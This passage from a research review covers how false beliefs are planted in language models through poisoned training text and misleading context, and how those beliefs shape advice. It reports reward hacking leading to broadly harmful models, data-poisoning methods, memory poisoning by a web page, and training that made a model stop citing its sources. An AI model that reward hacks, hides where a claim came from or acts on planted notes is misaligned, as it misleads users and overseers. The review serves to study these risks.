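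Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar limit when they studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Earlier research had found that models whose training lets them do this can become harmful in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models then spoke of it favourably. When later training taught them to reward hack, they became broadly harmful anyway. Telling the models during that later training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this. They conclude that training on documents can steer later behaviour when it adds a new association, but does not easily replace one the model already has. That fits the weak results for Slocum and colleagues' least plausible claims, which had the most existing knowledge to replace.

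### Holding on to the belief under challenge

People often question advice, so it matters whether a model will give up a false belief when asked if it is sure. Slocum and colleagues challenged their models in several ways. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim was true. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

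Models that had the claim only from a prompt often dropped it. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, unless it was one of the least plausible claims, and in the debates they sometimes tried to convince their opponent of it. The researchers also told an unmodified model to pretend that the false claims were true. It did well on simple questions but much worse once they also told it to examine its reasoning, so the trained models were doing more than this kind of pretending. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* cautions that a belief from synthetic documents may still be a form of role-play or appear only in some contexts, and that researchers can't check such a belief any better than they can check others.

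A trained-in belief can depend on context. The model trained on the false inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A user who asks the model to review its own assumptions could therefore get a correct review alongside calculations that still use the wrong law.

Longer reasoning made little difference to implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and varied the length of that reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. They told the model to consider contradictions and how reliable its knowledge was. It changed sides while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that current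 training may not reward questioning firmly held beliefs. Across several families of open models, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

Models give up beliefs instilled by other methods more easily. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models with edited opinions tend to return to their original view when challenged. Even before being challenged, they may support the new opinion with evidence that contradicts it. Sutradhar and Roger combined training with prompting. They fine-tuned one model on documents about many different claims, marking the claim at the start of each document so that the model would learn to accept any claim placed there. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, the share of answers that showed belief rose from 9% in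 the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, it came close to models trained on the claim itself, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. When a user repeatedly expressed doubt, it gave up the claims more often than those models did.

### Beliefs that turn up where they don't belong

A planted belief can also surface in answers to unrelated questions. One of the false claims Slocum and colleagues trained into a model was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous approval. In fact, its approval was controversial and it later left the market. When the training omitted precautions meant to keep the claim out of unrelated answers, the model brought up the drug when someone asked what to consider before starting a career in healthcare policy. The precautions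 made such mentions less frequent, but they remained more common than in the original model. This could expose people seeking advice to a false claim they would never have asked about, although it also gives the developer more chances to notice it.

The damage can be more general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability the models gave to "real" for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones. The fictional ones included well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. Models fine-tuned on a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell the real things from the fictional ones. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within the noise, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the damage.

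### From a false answer to a wrong choice

In Slocum and colleagues' practical tasks, a judge has to decide whether the false claim affected the answer. Tian and Rizoiu avoided the need for that judgment in their test, Guess the Capital, by using a fixed rule to turn facts into decisions.

Models were first trained on false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin." The main experiment used eight models and 1,000 false sentences per country. Each model trained on the false sentences had a matched control, which read the same text in the same order but with the true capitals. Neither model saw the game in training.

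The game has eight cards, which show the true capital, the false capital from training, and six other capitals. The model never sees the whole board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital of a country such as France is one of four named cities. A simple program then picks the card that best fits the seven answers. Because the program never changes, a different pick can only come from different answers.

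One wrong answer doesn't change which city the program picks. Each city has a pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in four places. If the model answers as for Paris but gets one question wrong, its answers differ from Paris's pattern in one place and from every other city's in at least three, so the program still picks Paris. Berlin beats Paris only if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of the four questions that separate them, or to two if the tie-break favours Berlin.

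| Model | False answer to direct questions, poisoned (%) | False choice in game, control → poisoned (%) | Correct choice in game, control → poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
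| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

On direct questions, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, they chose it only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. Some of these increases are no larger than the variation between runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the rate rose by 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4 across the poisoned runs. But the rate rose in all eight models.

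Most of the effect disappears before the program makes its choice. The smallest model picked the false capital in every direct comparison, and in 94.5% of cases when choosing among all eight cities by name. But on a single yes-or-no question that separated the true and false capitals, its answer favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for clean models.

A rough calculation shows how this leads to the rates in the game. Let *q* be the probability that the answer to a separating question favours the false capital. If the four answers were independent, the false capital would win at least three of them with probability

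4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴.

The formula gives about 0.21 for *q* = 0.424 and about 0.07 for *q* = 0.28, close to the observed rates of 21.3% and 6.9%. The match is partly luck, because the formula ignores ties and mistakes on the other three questions. Still, it suggests that the model's weak yes-or-no answers, rather than a quirk of the decision rule, keep the rate of false choices low.

The false capital may have had so little influence on those answers because the training text was repetitive. In the runs with the two smallest models, every sentence about a capital came from one of five templates. Slocum and colleagues' comparison of varied and repetitive documents suggests that such repetition would produce this pattern of near-perfect direct answers with little carry-over. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including model size and the kind of task.

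The game may therefore understate the effect of varied false text. But the amount of false text favored the attacker, since false sentences made up about 35% of the training text for the smallest models. When Tian and Rizoiu raised the number of false sentences to 4,000 per country, the gap in false choices grew to between 4.5 and 17.2 points in the six models they tested at that level.

Accuracy fell 3.3–26.4 points compared with the controls, more than the increase in choices of the false capital can explain. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points but chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so most of its new errors were other cities. The decision rule accounts for some of these errors. If two of the four answers that distinguish Paris from Berlin fit Paris and two fit Berlin, a third city can fit the whole set of answers better than either, so the planted claim can cause errors that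 look unrelated to it.

In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the two capitals belong to different groups and rose slightly where they belong to the same group, as one would expect if only the belief had changed. In a separate run with Gemma, accuracy also fell on the same-group questions, from 89.3% to 70.2%. A belief in Berlin gives no reason to get those wrong, so some of the loss is general damage. An auditor who looked only for advice that matched the planted claim would miss both kinds of error.

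### Facts that pass the direct question

With 500 false sentences per country, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, where a case is one country in one training run. These facts would have passed a check based on direct questions, but the models still sometimes chose the false capital for them in the game. The smaller model switched from the true to the false capital on 63 boards, and 26 of those involved a fact that had passed. The larger model switched on 18 boards, and 12 of those involved such a fact. Two clean models differed in this way on only about 3 boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

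The facts that passed did so only narrowly. Churina and colleagues measure the margin with Δ, the log probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, here averaged over the tokens in each answer. For the passing facts in the smaller model, Δ fell from 18.4 to 0.15, which leaves the true capital about 1.16 times as probable per token as the false one. For the facts that failed, it fell from 16.4 to −0.30. Δ fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, but it stayed above zero only for the facts that passed.

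Asking a model a direct question shows only whether its belief has crossed one threshold, and a decision may depend on a different one. If the model's estimate that the 70-year-old man has kidney disease falls from just above one third, the threshold for testing, to just below it, the model stops recommending the test. But if asked whether he probably has the disease, it would say no both before and after the change.

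The form of the direct question also affects the result. Tian and Rizoiu compared which capital a model rated as more probable with which one it wrote when asked. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 128 false sentences per country, wrote the false capital for 6 of 12 countries when asked for a city and for 11 when asked for a factual sentence. In 10 of these 17 cases, it rated the true capital as more probable. None of the three models they checked ever wrote the true capital while rating the false one as more probable.

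A general exam can fail to detect a false belief planted by training. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents that placed the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left, and the model then preferred the false location on all 12 of their targeted questions. MMLU, a widely used exam with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, has only two about where the spleen is, and the model got both right. Its overall score fell by 8 points, but a control model trained on the correct location lost almost as much, and the false content accounted for about 0.2 points of the drop.

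### A false story without its number

Capitals are simple facts, but real misinformation usually mixes several claims. Tian and Rizoiu's second study uses Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists over the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts inflated the number and misdescribed what had happened. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

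The researchers trained a Qwen model (called Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text and Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendices) on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a far smaller share than the false sentences in the capital experiments. The researchers then used twelve prompts to ask for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, without stating the false claim in any of them. With three training runs per condition, this gave 36 answers per condition.

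After the false posts, 15 of the 36 answers said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The count varied widely between runs, at 5, 2 and 8 out of 12. Ten of the twelve prompts never mention arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The claim appeared most often in answers to requests for a public briefing, in seven of nine. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the inflated number, 183, and one briefing said that police had arrested 13 people for arson. A search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

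To find out what taught the model the story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Whether the model claimed there had been arson arrests depended on the wording. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to that claim in 58.3% of answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages about charges over alleged arson never led to it, even with the false number, although the models repeated 183 in 41.7% of answers. Each percentage comes from 12 answers, but the gap between the two wordings is wide and appeared in all three training runs.

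To test decisions, the researchers asked each model how many people the police had charged and compared the number with two thresholds, 50 and 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Each condition had 48 replies, each compared with both thresholds, for a total of 96 decisions. As training continued, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 to 3 among models that had read the false posts, but their wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is still above both thresholds.

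Training on neutral text also led to many wrong decisions, 68 of 96 by the end, and training on corrected posts led to 48. With neutral text as the baseline, the false posts account for at most 18 of the 86 wrong decisions made by the model trained on them. Without that baseline, all 86 would be attributed to the posts, though the model would have made most of them anyway. No model in any condition gave the correct number at the end of training. All the models had also read true passages in which 183 was the number of people facing legal action of any kind, which may have raised their estimates.

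The researchers set the thresholds, so the test shows what would happen if someone acted on the model's number, not what the model would recommend. There is only weak evidence that the false story changed the model's own advice. Only one answer after the false posts based advice on an invented arrest, this did not recur in any other run, and the controls also invented premises. In this study, the false story clearly showed up in the model's briefings but hardly at all in its recommendations.

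### Correcting the fact

In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, continuing training without the false text, as a developer might do after discovering a false belief, didn't help. After further training on geography that left out the affected countries, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 of 165 to 146.

They also trained models on the true capitals. In one experiment, the poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B models had first been trained on text in which false sentences about the capitals replaced all the true ones. After about 2 million tokens of correction, these models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons. But in the game they chose it only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Clean models given the same correction chose it 88.4% of the time.

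The poisoned models played well before the correction, choosing the true capital on 81.1–93.5% of boards, and their performance collapsed during it. The paper describes this as correction restoring the fact but not the decisions built on it, although those decisions had needed little repair. The corrected models rarely chose the old false capital, doing so on only 25 of 825 boards. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong. Even on questions where the true and false capitals belonged to the same group, they were right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for corrected clean models.

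The experiment shows that overwriting facts twice can leave a model able to state them but not use them, at least in this setting. It therefore provides little evidence on whether a false belief survives correction. Users get bad advice whether the cause is a surviving false belief or the overwriting itself, and a developer who checked only the corrected facts would release the model without noticing the problem.

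The result comes from one small model and three training runs, each with its own set of 11 capitals. Tian and Rizoiu planned nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact. Six failed an initial test of whether the models could play the game. In two of the remaining three, some of the clean models also lost the ability to play during correction, so failures there can't be blamed on the poisoning.

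A milder form of poisoning, which added false sentences beside true ones, had no comparable effect. Correction brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, but accuracy in the game fell slightly, from 88.8% to 82.7%. This drop does not support Tian and Rizoiu's statement that most of the decision comes back. The poisoned models did better than corrected clean models in some runs and worse in others.

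The milder correction left a trace of the falsehood. The true capital's log probability exceeded the false one's by about 5 in the corrected poisoned models and by 13 to 17 in the clean ones. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, the corrected poisoned models complied on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72. The corrected models might therefore be easier to mislead with another round of false text, though nobody has tested this.

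In one small trial, stating the true capital in the prompt worked better than more training. A corrected model chose correctly on 43 of 55 boards with no added fact, on all 55 when the prompt stated the true capital, and on 44 when the prompt stated an irrelevant fact.

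## How conversation, documents and memory shift beliefs without retraining

Tian and Rizoiu's model chose the right capital on every board once the prompt stated it, although its weights had not changed. False text in the prompt can mislead a model in the same way. A model may have learned in training that kidney disease becomes more common with age, but if the system retrieves a leaflet that denies this, the model may advise the 70-year-old man against a test.

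### How a passage outweighs training

A language model predicts each word from its whole context. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, so a sentence in a document can influence an answer thousands of words later. Both that sentence and the knowledge stored in the model's weights affect how likely each possible answer is.

Churina and colleagues' measure Δ, which is positive when a model prefers the true answer to the false one, can roughly illustrate how a passage changes that preference. Suppose the true answer starts out six times as probable as the false one, so Δ is about 1.8. A passage that makes the false answer 20 times more probable relative to the true one lowers Δ by log 20, or about 3.0. This brings Δ to −1.2, and the model now prefers the false answer. If training had made the true answer 1,000 times as probable as the false one, the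 same passage would have lowered Δ from 6.9 to 3.9, and the model would still have preferred the true answer. Real passages don't have a fixed strength like this, because their effect also depends on the question and the wording.

Training teaches models to rely on context. If an invented town is the capital of France in a novel, it will probably still be the capital in later chapters, so a model predicts those chapters better by relying on the novel than on real geography. Post-training then rewards answers that use the details and documents a user supplies. An assistant that didn't use them would be of little use, because it would ignore a patient's new blood result or a clinic's revised policy.

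Reading the passage does not change the model's weights, so the effect normally ends with the conversation. It returns only if something puts the text back into the model's context, such as a saved memory or a search that retrieves the same document, or if the developer trains on the conversation, as in the experiments with user ratings.

### Asking before and after a task

Geng and colleagues measured these shifts in three stages. They first asked a model for its position on a question, or gave it a task that required it to take a side. The model then did something that filled its context with text. Finally, they repeated the question or task and counted how often the answer had changed.

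In some runs, the middle stage was an argument with another model about a moral dilemma or a borderline request. Both models tried to persuade each other in the debates, but only one did in the persuasion runs. In other runs, the model read a book or speech of up to 80,000 words, such as Marx's *Capital* or Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, or searched the web for material about it. The researchers then used 51 topics from US politics. To test behaviour, they gave the model tasks such as acting as a border officer and approving or denying an application.

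The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers arguments based on facts and data.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
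| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

For the debates, the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed, so the high figures don't measure how often an ordinary conversation would change GPT-5's position. Reading and research had smaller effects than debate on what the models said. The researchers suggest that research had less effect than reading because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

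In nine of the 20 pairs, actions changed more often than stated positions. This happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro after reading, and with five of the six models after research. The paper doesn't measure how often the answers would have changed if the researchers had asked twice with no reading or research in between, so it is unclear whether documents influence models' actions even when they hardly affect stated positions.

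That omission matters because models partly choose their words at random. Suppose a model picks its usual action with probability *p* each time, independently. Two picks then differ with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.85, this is 25.5%, almost exactly Gemini's rate of changed actions after reading. Gemini's rate also stayed between 23.1% and 33.3% for all 14 texts, whichever side they favoured, as it would if most of the changes were due to chance. The paper's statistical tests don't rule this out, because they compare the rate of changes with zero, and random variation alone would produce some changes.

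Grok 4's results are much harder to attribute to chance. After four of the seven conservative texts, 59.0–70.3% of its actions changed, compared with 10.3–23.1% after the progressive ones. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, the same four texts moved it between 44.9 and 56.3 points away from the side it had started on. No progressive text moved it more than 1.2 points on average. The models began with mostly progressive answers, which left less room for progressive texts to change them, but that can't explain why the conservative ones had such a large effect. (Grok's changes in action across the 14 texts average 32.5%, well above the 23.3% in the paper's summary table. On the higher figure, Grok's actions also changed more than its statements after reading.)

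GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated positions early in the persuasion runs, but their actions continued to shift further as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten. Simply asking the models again would not produce that increase.

The actions are also an imperfect sign of a political belief. In one published example, the model denied entry to an applicant who lacked a required visa, and the model judging the results counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who only wanted to follow the existing rules would also have denied entry.

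Removing the passages about a topic may not stop a text from shifting a model's position on it. When the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences in each text that were most closely related to a survey question, Grok still changed its position in 90.0% of cases after reading the conservative texts. It changed equally often when it read only those 200 sentences. The test used only three conservative texts and ten topics, but it suggests that a book's general outlook can shift answers on subjects the book barely discusses.

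### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

Moral and political questions rarely have an agreed answer, so a change in position is not necessarily an error. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used 1,236 yes-or-no questions with answers marked as correct, on general knowledge, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answers. After each of four persuasive turns, the researchers asked the model being tested the question again and left that exchange out of the conversation, so that the check would not influence later turns.

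Their measure of robustness is 100 minus the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly at first but incorrectly by the fourth turn. Averaged over six models, robustness was 43.5% for general knowledge, 37.7% for hateful posts and 18.0% for medicine. GPT-4o-mini, the most robust of the six, scored 84.0% on general knowledge and 42.9% on medicine. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, so these scores may not apply to current assistants. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 49.3%, while the 72-billion-weight version averaged 32.5%.

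Average robustness fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject when researchers asked the model how confident it was. They had expected the question to strengthen the model's resistance, as stating an attitude can do in people. When a model did change its answer, its reported confidence had usually declined over the preceding turns. A developer might therefore use a falling score as a warning that an answer is about to change, but asking for the score could make the change more likely.

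A standing instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness from 60.1% to 95.0% on the questions used to compare defences. The same instruction raised Llama 3.3 70B's robustness only from 13.1% to 39.2%, and barely raised Qwen 2.5 7B's. Fine-tuning on examples of earlier failures brought GPT-4o-mini to 98.6% but left the Llama model at 13.7%. Every argument in the study favoured a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would get a perfect score. The difference between resisting wrong arguments and ignoring all arguments matters for advice, because a user may be trying to correct the model's mistake.

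### Fabricated evidence and the advice that follows

People also give models documents that are presented as factual. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, built a set of 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. The claims range from obvious falsehoods to slight distortions, and each comes with three fabricated pieces of supporting evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote the claims and the evidence, revising the evidence over several rounds until it looked credible. The tested models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

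The evidence raised the models' ratings by 93.0% on average. Their average rating rose from about 1.8, which is clear disbelief, to 3.4, which is slightly above the midpoint. The 93.0% is a relative increase, not the share of claims the models came to believe, and it depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, the average would roughly triple, from 0.8 to 2.4.

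GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. First drafts of the evidence instead lowered the rating slightly, to 1.72. A single revised piece raised GPT-5's ratings by 85.4%. GPT-5's average rating for false claims that had circulated in the real world also rose, from 1.65 to 3.14, after five rounds of revision.

Qwen-turbo was more credulous when it reasoned in writing before answering, giving ratings 23.1% higher than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that reasoning models tend to build a coherent account from the premises they receive rather than check those premises against what they know. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a judgment "based on the provided evidence".

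To test whether the shift also changed the models' advice, Wan and colleagues asked them 800 questions, such as whether the user should get vaccinated, before and after adding the evidence. GPT-5 then rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, and a rating of 3 or less out of 5 counted as a change. By this standard, 29% of GPT-5's suggestions changed, as did 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's.

The paper's introduction describes the 29% as cautious recommendations that became riskier, while its results section describes them as suggestions that changed, with cautious ones often becoming potentially harmful. The data show only that 29% changed, because the rating measured similarity, not risk. An answer that became more cautious would count the same as one that became reckless. The paper gives one example of a riskier answer but no count of such cases.

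The 29% rate of changed advice comes from 800 questions, all drawn from cases in which GPT-5 first recognised a claim as false and then accepted it after reading the evidence. The rate would probably be lower across all 4,800 claims, because GPT-5 continued to reject many of them. The prompt for advice also included the model's own explanation of its belief rating. In Tian and Rizoiu's capitals experiment, naming the false city first made a model much more likely to use it in the next answer, and the explanation may have had a similar effect.

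Most of the advice still did not change, although the belief behind it had. This could be partly because some changes in belief were too small to alter the best decision. If a claim makes a vaccine seem slightly less effective, for example, vaccination may still be clearly worthwhile. Other questions may have had little to do with the claim.

### A warning before the evidence

As a defence, Wan and colleagues had a second model read each piece of evidence, identify the belief it was meant to instil and write a warning to place in front of it. The warnings lowered belief ratings by an average of 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. GPT-4.1 wrote the most effective warnings, but it had also written the evidence. GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with GPT-4.1's warnings and to 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B's. Both are still well above the 1.94 that GPT-5 gave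 without any evidence.

GPT-4.1's warnings removed a little over half of the increase, far more than the warnings inside training documents did in *Negation Neglect*. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but there is reason to expect a gap, because a model can apply a warning in its context to the text that follows, whereas training mainly teaches it to predict that text.

One weakness of the defence is that the second model was instructed to issue a warning whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, and genuine evidence does that too. The main results cover only false claims, so they don't show whether the warnings help a model tell good evidence from bad or simply make it doubt everything. They also cover only the effect on belief, not on the 800 advice questions.

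### Going along with a claim

A model can use a claim from its context while showing signs that it does not accept the claim. One sign is that the model attributes the claim to the prompt. In Sutradhar and Roger's work, the original Qwen3-8B usually did this when it followed a false claim given without supporting evidence.

They also examined the model's internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in the middle layers into the words it makes more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared as the model processed answers that accepted the claim. The original model seldom wrote such answers, so the researchers took them from a model they had trained to accept claims in its prompt. In the original model, the signal was much stronger than when the prompt contained no claim. In the trained model, it was no stronger for a false claim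 than for a true one.

This suggests that a prompt can change a model's answer without making the model treat the claim as true. It also fits the finding that models often drop a prompted claim when someone challenges it. But the words the lens detects may have other causes, such as a conflict between two statements in the text. A bare claim is also a weaker test than Wan and colleagues' fabricated evidence, which gave the models reasons to believe.

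Ordinary models tend to cite the prompt as the source of a claim, but training can weaken this tendency. After Sutradhar and Roger further rewarded their trained model for acting on a claim without mentioning its source, it cited the prompt less often. They caution that this could have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without strengthening its belief in the claim.

The training also shows how a temporary belief can become permanent. The model was meant to accept a claim only while the prompt contained it, and at the training rate chosen for the study, it did. At two higher rates, it stated false claims even when the prompt didn't include them.

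### When changing one's mind is right

A model that never changed its estimates would be a poor adviser, so a shift after reading something is not in itself a fault. Probability theory gives a standard for how large it should be. Write the odds of a claim as the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. After reading a text, the odds should be

new odds = old odds × *P*(text if the claim is true) / *P*(text if the claim is false).

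If the model puts the 70-year-old man's probability of kidney disease at 0.30, the odds are 3 to 7. A blood result that is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it raises the odds to 6 to 7, a probability of 0.46. If the threshold for recommending a test is one third, the advice should change from not testing to testing. An advertisement for test kits, however well written, should leave the estimate at 0.30 because it would look the same whether or not he was ill.

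Wan and colleagues' experiment is less clear-cut. Suppose a model considers a claim 5% likely, and a credible report is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One report should raise the probability to about 21%, and three independent reports should raise it to 87%. If the second and third only repeat the first, it should stay at 21%. If somebody would have invented all three whether or not the claim was true, it should stay at 5%. With three reports, the model reads the same texts in each case, so the right response depends on where they came from, which a fabricated source can hide.

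People also found this evidence hard to judge. Two misinformation specialists rated a sample of 200 pieces without looking anything up, and judged 89.5% of them at least moderately credible. It is therefore not obviously irrational for a model to raise its estimate after reading such text, particularly when the distortions are subtle. Raising it is harder to defend for obvious falsehoods, where the model's existing knowledge should count for more, but GPT-5's rating for those also rose, from 1.19 to 2.86. In both cases, a system that can search would do better to look for an independent source than to guess from the style of the text.

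Other shifts are clearly faults because nothing in the context bears on the answer. In Huang and colleagues' study, asking GPT-4o-mini for a confidence score lowered its robustness by 18.7 percentage points on average, even though the request adds no information about a medical question. A system prompt describing the model as having low self-esteem also made it give in more often.

Political questions need a different standard, since they may have no true answer for the model to approach. A book can offer good reasons to change one's view of rent control, but a user who asks an assistant to summarise a conservative book and then asks what to do about rent probably doesn't expect the summary to determine the advice. A reasonable check is whether the model would give similar advice after reading the best arguments from both sides in either order. Geng and colleagues tested each text separately,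 so their results don't show whether the models would pass this check.

### Saved memory

Many assistants now save notes about the user and insert them into the context of later conversations, so a shift in belief can persist for that user even though the model's weights haven't changed. An update that was right in one conversation may be wrong in a later one. If an assistant saves a user's abnormal blood result but not the normal result from a repeat test, the abnormal result can keep influencing its advice.

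Memory poisoning is getting an assistant to save text that is false or serves the attacker. For instance, a web page might lead an assistant to save a note that a certain lender is especially trustworthy. When the user asks weeks later where to borrow money, the note is in the context with the question, although the page no longer is. Unlike poisoned training data, the note affects only the accounts that saved it, and it can take effect the same day.

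A short note can also lose information that the original page contained. If an assistant reads on a lender's own website that the lender is trustworthy, but saves only "this lender is trustworthy", weak evidence later looks like an established fact. An assistant that names its sources might tell the user that it remembers the lender as trustworthy, but it couldn't name the website unless the note included it. Saving the source and date with each note would let the model and the user judge whether to rely on it.

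Geng and colleagues repeated their questions immediately after each task, and Huang and colleagues kept each conversation to a single session, so neither study measured how strongly such notes change later advice. A saved note is usually much shorter than a debate or a book, which may weaken its effect, but the assistant can reread it every time the user asks for advice. Users who can see the assistant's notes can find and delete a false one, which they can't do with a belief in the weights.

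## How closely recommendations follow beliefs

Deleting a false note from an assistant's memory, or training a false belief out of its weights, improves its advice only if the advice depended on that belief. Researchers disagree about how often advice depends on beliefs in this way. Some find that a capable model acts on something like a single degree of belief about each case, which shapes its stated probability, its recommendation and its willingness to bet. Others find that what a model says about a claim doesn't match how it uses the claim.

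If models act on a single degree of belief, a developer could measure a belief shift with a few questions and work out from the decision threshold which patients would get different advice. If they don't, either the measured beliefs or the advice might change without the other changing.

### One number behind sixteen answers

The best evidence for a single degree of belief comes from Smolin and Wilder, who gave a model 16 separate prompts for each of 500 patients. Three prompts asked how likely kidney disease was, with the answer given as a number, one of five ranges, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked only whether to recommend screening. Four stated a probability at which to screen, four offered a bet on whether the patient had the disease, and four stated how much worse a missed case was than a needless test.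 The stakes match across these three groups of four. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one calls for the same choice as a screening threshold of one third.

Smolin and Wilder did the same with 500 situations from Werewolf, a party game about identifying a hidden enemy, and 500 comparisons from social science experiments. In each comparison, the model had to predict which of two conditions would give the higher average result. The models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

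Their statistical model gives each case one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which stands for the language model's degree of belief. For a decision such as whether to screen, it assumes that

logit Pr(act) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The numbers *a* and *b* can differ between prompts but are the same for every case. Smolin and Wilder require *b* to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. The probability that the language model states fixes the scale, because the statistical model assumes that this equals *z* on average.

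The language model acts half the time when the right-hand side is zero. That happens when logit(*z*) = −*a*/*b*, so the implied threshold is

*z* = logit⁻¹(−*a*/*b*).

An imaginary model with *a* = 1.386 and *b* = 2 has −*a*/*b* = −0.693, so its threshold is 1/(1 + *e*^0.693), or one third. Suppose a false belief lowers this model's estimate for the 70-year-old man from 0.36 to 0.30. The logit of *z* falls from −0.575 to −0.847, and the chance that the model recommends screening falls from 56% to 42%. A second imaginary model has *a* = 13.86 and *b* = 20, which gives the same threshold. With the same shift in belief, its chance of recommending screening falls from 91% to 4%. About 14 in 100 such patients therefore lose the recommendation with the first model and 87 in 100 with the second, because a larger *b* makes advice change more sharply around the threshold.

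Smolin and Wilder set aside some cases to test whether one number per case is enough. For these, they estimated *z* from the three probability answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases that the language model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 across the three subjects. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed general ability. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

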